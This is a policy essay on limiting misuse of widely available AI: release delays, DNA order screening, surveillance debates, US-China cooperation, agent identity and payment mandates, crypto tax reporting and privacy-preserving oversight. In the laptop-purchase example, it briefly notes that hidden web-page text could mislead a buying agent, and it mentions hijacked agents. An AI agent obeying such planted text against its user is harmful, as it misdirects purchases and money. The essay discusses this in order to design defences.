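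Toner also wants to lengthen the buffer between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its spread. Developers can delay open releases, and governments can learn about the ability from uplift trials before it spreads. In April 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

The two sides agree on more than the title of Toner's essay suggests. *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that restriction is not a permanent solution and that it mainly gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. Toner supports limited delays and thinks many people who call for nonproliferation want something similar. The two sides differ mainly over what to do after the first few years, when restriction would have to become much more invasive to keep working.

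A short buffer makes early preparation more valuable. Suppose a water company starts replacing its computers when a new hacking ability appears in closed models. If the work takes 24 months and the ability reaches open-weight models after six, the company will be exposed for 18 months. Delaying the open release by three months cuts this to 15, while starting the work a year earlier cuts it to six. Most governments can't make a foreign developer delay a release, but they can start preparing at home at any time.

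Preparation may still fail. Toner acknowledges that the buffer might be too short if AI advances very quickly or several threats arrive at once. She also acknowledges that someone could suddenly find a way to make already released models much better at hacking. That ability would then be widespread before society had prepared for it.

### Checking orders for DNA

Some controls on materials keep working after an AI model has spread. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for placing it. The same checks apply whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot, a downloaded model or a textbook.

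Restrictions on ordering DNA place little burden on the public, because few people outside laboratories order it. Scientists who study dangerous diseases face extra paperwork and delays, and people with no university or company affiliation may struggle to prove a legitimate purpose.

AI could make screening harder by redesigning a dangerous protein so that its genetic sequence looks unfamiliar. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues tested screening software against such redesigned proteins and found that it missed some. They worked with the software's suppliers to improve it, and the updated versions caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The researchers used computer predictions to judge which designs were likely to work and did not make the proteins. Screening software will need regular updates, as defenses against hacking do.

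Screening also depends on every supplier taking part, since a customer refused by one company may try another. In 2023 President Biden ordered rules that would make scientists with federal funding buy from companies that screen orders. President Trump ordered a revision of those rules in May 2025. A company that screens voluntarily pays for the checks and may lose customers to one that doesn't, so there is a good case for a legal requirement.

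Experts expect screening and AI safeguards to work well together. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked biology experts and skilled forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people is. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance per year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The estimate fell to 0.4% if there were also mandatory DNA screening and strong safeguards on closed models. These figures are opinions about something that has hardly ever happened.

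### Would a vulnerable world justify watching everyone?

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if some invention let almost anyone cause mass destruction. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been good or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If people could make nuclear bombs at home, a few probably would, and cities might not survive.

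Bostrom argues that a civilization in this position might need extremely effective policing to prevent attacks. His most extreme example is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. Bostrom does not recommend building this today and recognizes that a government could use it to oppress people.

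The most important objection to total surveillance is that a system built to prevent one kind of catastrophe could make tyranny permanent. People under a bad government can usually still meet, complain and organize against it, but under total surveillance the government would hear their first conversation. Toner observes that some people concerned with AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term solution, and urges anyone who means something milder to say so.

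The surveillance system would have to be almost perfect. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and had the means, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world. Stopping 99.99% of them would still leave a 55% chance that at least one succeeded. The system would also have to cover every country, including those that refused to take part, and be run by trustworthy people.

The argument also depends on someone having drawn a black ball, and there is little evidence yet that AI is one. In the largest laboratory trial, most novices failed to complete the basic steps for making a virus, whether or not they used AI. If imagining a dangerous technology were enough to justify surveillance, governments could justify it at any time. Vaccines, software fixes and DNA screening can also make the world less vulnerable without anyone monitoring private conversations.

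Even so, people who reject Bostrom's panopticon have reason to take the argument seriously, because an AI-enabled attack deadlier than those of September 2001 might lead the public to demand more surveillance than it accepted then. Narrow controls that prevent such an attack could protect civil liberties as well as lives.

### Can the United States and China cooperate?

Since 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have brought American and Chinese experts together to discuss AI and national security. In an essay from this dialogue, Chan proposes three ways for the American and Chinese governments to cooperate against misuse of AI by non-state actors.

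The American and Chinese governments could agree on common guardrails for what AI models may do in hacking, chemistry and biology, so that an attacker would gain nothing by switching from an American model to a Chinese one. They could share information about people who try to misuse AI, including their prompts, methods and likely aims. They could also set up hotlines for emergencies. If a criminal group attacked an American power grid and made it look like China's work, a quick conversation might stop the two governments from blaming each other.

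Sharing information about suspects would be the riskiest of these for citizens, because the governments disagree about who is dangerous. If Chinese officials called a peaceful activist abroad a terrorist, an American company that handed over the activist's conversations would be helping to persecute them. The governments could reduce this danger by sharing technical patterns of misuse without names.

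The other contributors doubt that the proposals would be enough. Michael O'Hanlon thinks such measures will probably work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose instead of using advanced technology against each other. He also notes that governments have struggled to create a system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Qi favors small steps on specific dangers, such as similar safeguards on how AI models answer chemical and biological questions, which could build trust without requiring agreement on political values.

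Zheng Lefeng questions the comparison with nuclear weapons. Governments kept nuclear weapons from terrorists partly by controlling scarce materials, whereas AI is cheap, commercial and easy to copy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would reply that advanced chips are scarce and governments can track them, but if Toner is right, this will help only until a given capability needs fewer chips. Because AI spreads so easily, Zheng wants any agreement between the United States and China to lead to a wider one, including through the United Nations. The first official talks on AI between the two countries, held in Geneva in May 2024, produced no substantive results.

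The talks in autumn 2026 produced somewhat more. After a September summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The channel resembles Chan's hotline, but its value will depend on whether officials use it in a crisis.

In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US,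 China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Such an agreement would restrain the two armies, but not a criminal or terrorist with a downloaded model.

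## How could states govern AI agents and money, and strengthen institutions?

A criminal with a downloaded model still has to buy things, move money and deal with people who may ask who is responsible. Governments can step in at those points whichever model the criminal uses. They can also prepare courts, tax offices and utilities to cope when these interventions fail.

### Who answers for an agent?

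A license plate lets the police trace a car to its owner without revealing the owner's name to passers-by. Alan Chan, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, has worked on two proposals for similar systems for AI agents. One of them, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), would give each running copy of an AI system a unique identifier, linked to facts such as who runs it and whether it has caused trouble before. Each copy gets its own identifier because an attacker may hijack one person's agent while everyone else's works normally.

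*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses "identity binding" to mean checking who a person is and tying that identity to an agent or its actions, which an identifier alone doesn't do. A trusted intermediary could keep the person's name and release it to a court, while a shop would learn only that a real person is responsible. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) would also link actions to the developer and the company running the agent, which helps when the user did nothing wrong.

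Agents can also create other agents. If someone orders an influence campaign and the agent starts 500 copies, each writing to one voter, an investigator would learn very little from 500 unrelated IDs. An agent's ID could therefore record which agent created it, so that the investigator could trace all 500 copies to one user.

### Buying a laptop

Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses three signed statements, called mandates, when an AI agent buys something for a person. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) lists them as intent, cart and payment.

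Marta first signs the intent mandate to buy a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory for no more than €800. Her agent looks for sellers. In a similar example in *Binding Agent ID* (2025), the buyer's agent and the shop's agent verify each other before they discuss stock, so that the buyer doesn't pay an impostor. The shop then signs an offer for a particular laptop at €760, and Marta accepts it with the cart mandate. The payment mandate shows the payment company what she authorized. Her bank moves the money, and the shop sends the laptop.

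If all this worked, each party would know part of the story:

| Party | Would know | Might not know |
|---|---|---|
| The company running the agent | Marta's request and the laptops the agent compared | Whether the right laptop arrived |
| The shop | The agent's ID, the order and the delivery address | Marta's original request |
| Marta's bank | Her legal identity, the shop and the price | Why the agent chose this laptop |
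| The tax office | The sale, if the shop or a payment company reports it | That an agent was involved |

Suppose the laptop arrives with only 8 gigabytes of memory. If the signed cart promised 16, the shop is at fault. If the cart said 8, it's harder to tell who is at fault, because the signatures prove that Marta accepted the cart but not that it matched her request, as *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out. Hidden text on a web page could also have misled the agent before anyone signed. To find out, an investigator would need to know which pages the agent read and how it interpreted the request. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that payment records should cover these steps too. But such a detailed record would also reveal Marta's reading, so someone would have to keep it safe.

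It is also unclear who should pay for an agent's mistake. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents as of April 2026. Courts can often resolve such cases under ordinary law if they know who is behind the system. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

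A reasonable rule for Marta's laptop would put the loss on whoever could most easily have prevented it. That might be the shop if it lied, the AI company if its agent ignored a plain instruction, or Marta if she approved a cart that clearly listed 8 gigabytes.

Payment systems can also limit the damage in advance. In the International Monetary Fund note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) suggest separating an AI's choice of what to buy from the fixed rules that determine whether money moves. A hijacked agent might then choose a bad laptop, but the rules would stop it from spending €8,000.

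### What an unregistered agent escapes

If Marta runs her agent on an open-weight model on her own computer, no AI company issues the agent an ID or stores its conversations. But her bank still knows who she is, and the shop still needs a delivery address. The agent is much harder to trace if it pays from a crypto wallet and buys something that needs no delivery, such as computing time.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommend that payment services let agents without IDs make transactions, but limit how fast they can do so. Suppose the limit is €500 a day per wallet. One wallet would need 200 days to move €100,000, but 200 wallets could do it in a day. The limit therefore works only if opening another wallet costs money or requires an identity check. Criminals can also steal IDs or pay people to lend their names, as they already do with bank accounts.

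Certificates that an AI agent is trustworthy could mislead people too. Chan, Wei and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without it. Badly run certification can attract the firms that most need a good reputation.

Agent IDs can also harm honest people, since losing anonymity can expose whistleblowers or discourage them from coming forward. An agent that downloads public contracts doesn't need an ID, but the case for requiring one is much stronger when an agent moves large sums. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too early to tell whether agent identity schemes would work at scale.

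### Names behind accounts and companies

Banks and crypto exchanges already have to check who their customers are, and FATF's "Travel Rule" requires them to pass on the sender's and recipient's details with a transfer. FATF (2026) reports that, of the 109 jurisdictions that answered a question about the Travel Rule, 91 had put it into law for crypto companies by mid-2026. But 55 of those 91 had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action on it.

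Some crypto exchanges serve customers in countries where they have no license and advise them to disguise their location. Others pose as ordinary customers to open accounts at licensed exchanges. Banning crypto doesn't solve this by itself. FATF found no progress in punishing illegal providers among countries that have banned it.

Officials need to know a company's beneficial owner, the person who really owns or controls it. Britain opened a public register of these owners in 2016 but for years accepted names without checking them. Since November 2025 it has been phasing in identity checks for owners and directors. A smuggler could once have invented 40 directors for 40 shell companies. With proper checks, the smuggler needs 40 real people, any of whom might talk, or has to reuse a few, which links the companies.

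Other governments have moved the opposite way. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners to it. In 2022 the European Union's highest court ended general public access to ownership registers because that access intruded on privacy, though EU rules adopted in 2024 restore it for journalists and campaigners who work on money laundering.

### Bringing crypto into the tax system

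The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, wrote the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework to extend third-party reporting to crypto. 品傳媒's *香港立法會通過CARF加密資產稅務申報法案 2027年起服務商須蒸集用戶資料* (2026), a report on Hong Kong's new law, explains that exchanges and brokers must collect each foreign customer's identity, tax residence and total transactions. If the customer is a company, the exchange or broker must also identify the people who control it. Tax offices then share the information with the customer's home country.

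By December 2025, 75 jurisdictions had committed to crypto tax reporting rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Crypto Reporting Rules Committed to by 75 Countries, OECD Says* (2025). Britain is among the 48 that plan to exchange data first, in 2027, and its companies began collecting the data in January 2026, according to Vixio's *Crypto Firms in 48 Jurisdictions Face New Tax Reporting Rules*. Hong Kong passed its law on November 4, 2026 and will start exchanging data in 2028. Switzerland will also start in 2028 and has approved 57 partners, including every EU country (Faridi (2026), *Swiss Federal Council Names 57 Partner Jurisdictions For Crypto Tax Reporting*). In October 2026, Australia was still consulting on a draft law that would also make exchanges report on Australian residents (Australian Treasury, *Crypto asset tax transparency*, 2026).

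The OECD's Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF) has large gaps in coverage. KoinX, which sells crypto tax software, reports in *OECD CARF Statistics for 2026* that the United States will start exchanging information only in 2029 and that India had made no commitment as of February 2026.

The first exchanges are due in 2027, so nobody can yet measure how much tax the framework recovers. According to OECD figures in VATupdate's *OECD Strengthening Capacities to Advance Tax Transparency and Mobilise Domestic Resources* (2026), earlier transparency standards have helped governments identify at least €135 billion in extra revenue since 2009, though some of that money might have come in without them.

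Even partial reporting could make a big difference. Suppose it covers 80% of crypto income, and people cheat at the rates Danish auditors found, 0.3% on reported income and 37% on the rest. The overall evasion rate would be

0.8 × 0.3% + 0.2 × 37% = 7.6%,

instead of 37% with no reporting. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because a crypto trader can switch to an unreported channel much more easily than a teacher can.

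The obvious way to avoid oversight is a payment between two self-held wallets, which no company has to check or report. FATF calls this a structural gap. Of the 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk, 58 rated it high, but only 31 of 133 collect and assess data on the size of the market. The OECD framework narrows the gap slightly by requiring exchanges to report the total each customer sends to outside wallets. A tax office may learn that a customer moved €50,000 off an exchange, but not what the customer did with it next.

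The same rules apply to AI agents only through their owners. If an agent trades through an exchange account, the exchange reports the account's owner, whether a person or a program placed the order. If the agent uses its own wallet, probably nobody reports anything. FATF's 2026 update treats AI agents mainly as tools that criminals can use, for example to find weaknesses in financial software. It leaves open how a company should identify an agent used legitimately.

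Arnold's RUSI paper on North Korea and Iran makes more specific proposals. An agent that connects to a bank would carry an identity token linked to a verified person. Cloud companies would check who rents enough computing power to run networks of agents, though this would miss anyone using a small model at home. Payment systems would freeze suspicious chains of transfers, such as money that crosses ten jurisdictions in ten seconds, for a person to review. This last measure seems unlikely to affect many honest customers, since few need to move money that way. Launderers could respond by spreading the transfers over ten hours, but that would give investigators more time.

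### Proving a tax payment without showing every transaction

Each of these measures gives officials more private data. Structured transparency, a term Andrew Trask and colleagues introduced in 2020, means designing a system so that people can learn an agreed fact without learning all the information behind it.

Take a trader who made gains of €200, €500 and €300 on three crypto sales and owes 20% tax. The exchange could send the tax office each gain in a mathematical "seal", which hides the number but prevents anyone from changing it later. Some seals have the useful property that

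seal(200) + seal(500) + seal(300) = seal(1,000).

The tax office adds up the sealed numbers without opening them. The trader then opens only the total, so the office can confirm that it is €1,000 and that the trader paid €200, but never learns the size of each sale. The trader can't leave out a sale, because the seals came from the exchange. But the method can't reveal a sale that no exchange recorded, and an investigator looking for a suspicious pattern of small payments would need a court order to open the individual seals.

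In 2015, Estonian statisticians used a related technology, secure multiparty computation, to study whether students who worked during university were less likely to graduate on time. Several computers each held fragments of the data that were meaningless on their own, and calculated the answer together. This let the statisticians combine about ten million tax records with half a million education records without seeing any individual's record. The method can therefore work at national scale for a statistical question planned in advance. Using it to catch criminals is harder, because someone eventually has to identify the suspects.

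### Should officials be able to see private data?

Arnold argues that privacy law puts banks at a disadvantage because a bank in Singapore can't train its crime detector on a London bank's transactions, while criminals can learn from any leaked data they find. Arnold wants a protected store where banks could pool transactions, with names replaced by codes, to train models that detect the financing of weapons programs. In Project Hertha, an experiment run by the Bank for International Settlements, analyzing patterns across a whole payment system improved detection of new kinds of crime by 26%. The experiment used artificial data, so the gain with real customers could be smaller.

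Replacing names with codes also gives weak protection. In a 2015 study of 1.1 million people's credit card records, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that the places and dates of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of the people. A database built to catch arms dealers would therefore reveal much about everyone else, and a later government could extend its use to tax debts or protest donations.

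Encrypted messages raise the same dispute. Police argue that a warrant is useless if no one can open the messages it covers. Security engineers reply that other people will also try to use any access built for the police. In 2024 it emerged that Chinese state-linked hackers had broken into US phone companies, including systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. The following year Apple withdrew its most secure cloud storage option in Britain after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access to encrypted data.

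Structured transparency can ease this dispute but not end it. It works when officials can say in advance what they want to know, such as whether a trader paid enough tax, but a detective often doesn't know which question to ask until after reading the files. In those cases, a warrant for one suspect's records is much less dangerous than permanent access to everyone's. Warrants require courts that can decide quickly, since suspects can move crypto abroad while a judge is reading the application.

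### Adapting to AI that everyone has

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while taking its abilities and their spread as given. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. To protect a water company from hackers, for example, governments could agree to extradite them, help the company detect intrusions, and keep spare pumps and tankers ready.

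The effects of these measures multiply. If a government cuts the number of attacks, their success rate and the damage per successful attack by 30% each, expected harm falls to 0.7³, or 34%, of what it was. No single measure has to be very effective, which is encouraging for a country that can't control what foreign AI companies release.

Public offices need their own capacity. In the earlier example of a single queue, an office that could answer 10 requests a week and received 9.5 made people wait two weeks on average. If AI tools and extra staff raised its capacity to 12, the average wait would fall to less than three days (1 ÷ (12 − 9.5) weeks). El Khoury urges governments to hire and keep data scientists and financial crime specialists. In one crypto fraud case, US investigators had to trace thousands of wallets used to cheat more than 400 victims before they could seize $225 million.

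Simpler rules would leave less for anyone's AI to argue about. In 1991 a British tribunal had to decide whether Jaffa Cakes were cakes, which were free of value-added tax, or chocolate-covered biscuits, which were not. It ruled that they were cakes. New Zealand taxes nearly all food at the same rate, so a baker there has no reason to hire a lawyer, or an AI agent, to argue that a biscuit is a cake. The drawback is that poor families pay tax on bread, and a government can compensate them with cash only if it knows who they are.

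### What happened when shoppers asked for receipts

A reform tried in the Brazilian state of São Paulo could still work against a firm staffed by AI. From 2007, the state gave shoppers tax rebates and lottery tickets if they asked for a receipt with their taxpayer number on it. They could then check online whether the shop had reported the sale, and complain if it hadn't. In a 2019 article, the economist Joana Naritomi compared retailers with wholesalers, which sold mostly to other businesses, and estimated that the program raised retailers' reported revenue by at least 21% over four years.

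A firm that replaces its bookkeepers with software still has customers who can report its sales. A São Paulo program gave shoppers a reason to do so. The program predates AI agents, and it would do less against a firm whose customers are abroad or pay in crypto. It also gave the state a record of what millions of named people bought, and from which shop.

### Protecting the people who watch the state

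Citizens need more access to government data if the government is going to have more access to theirs. An agency could let approved researchers and newsrooms search its complete payment records through a system like Estonia's, which would show patterns without exposing individual benefit claimants. An independent body would have to approve the researchers and newsrooms, because an agency that chose its own monitors would probably choose lenient ones.

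Volunteer security researchers, journalists and campaigners also need legal protection. Since 2022 the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute security research done in good faith, which helps a volunteer who finds a flaw in a public website. But this is a policy, not a law, so the next administration can withdraw it. A 2024 EU directive lets courts quickly dismiss baseless lawsuits meant to silence journalists and campaigners, but only in cross-border cases. Neither measure would have stopped the FBI from taking a reporter's laptops in a leak investigation. To prevent that, a country needs limits on when police can search a journalist's home and an independent judge to enforce them.

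### A more capable state is also more dangerous

The strongest reason to hesitate over these reforms is that people who would abuse their records and tools may gain control of them, as happened with some in Afghanistan. This can happen to a well-run state too. Dutch officials built Amsterdam's population registry before the Second World War for ordinary administration, but the German occupiers used it to find Jews, so members of the Dutch resistance set fire to it in 1943. A national system of agent IDs, company owners and crypto transactions could reveal far more, and it would be impossible to destroy every copy.

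Bullock and colleagues recommend privacy technology, human oversight inside agencies and new ways for citizens to take part in decisions. These safeguards work best when they are hard to reverse. A future government can quickly repeal a rule against reading transaction records, but it can't read records that the state never collected. The sealed tax total is therefore safer than São Paulo's receipts, and it is safer for a bank to hold Marta's name until a court asks for it than for a ministry to hold everyone's name.

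Refusing to build any state capacity also harms people. If the tax office can't find large evaders, it will collect more from people whose employers report their wages. If courts take three years to hear a case, a tenant can't use them against a landlord or the police. Some reforms, such as faster courts, simpler rules and public ownership registers, strengthen a state while making it easier to restrain. A government that is unsure how far to trust its successors could start with those.
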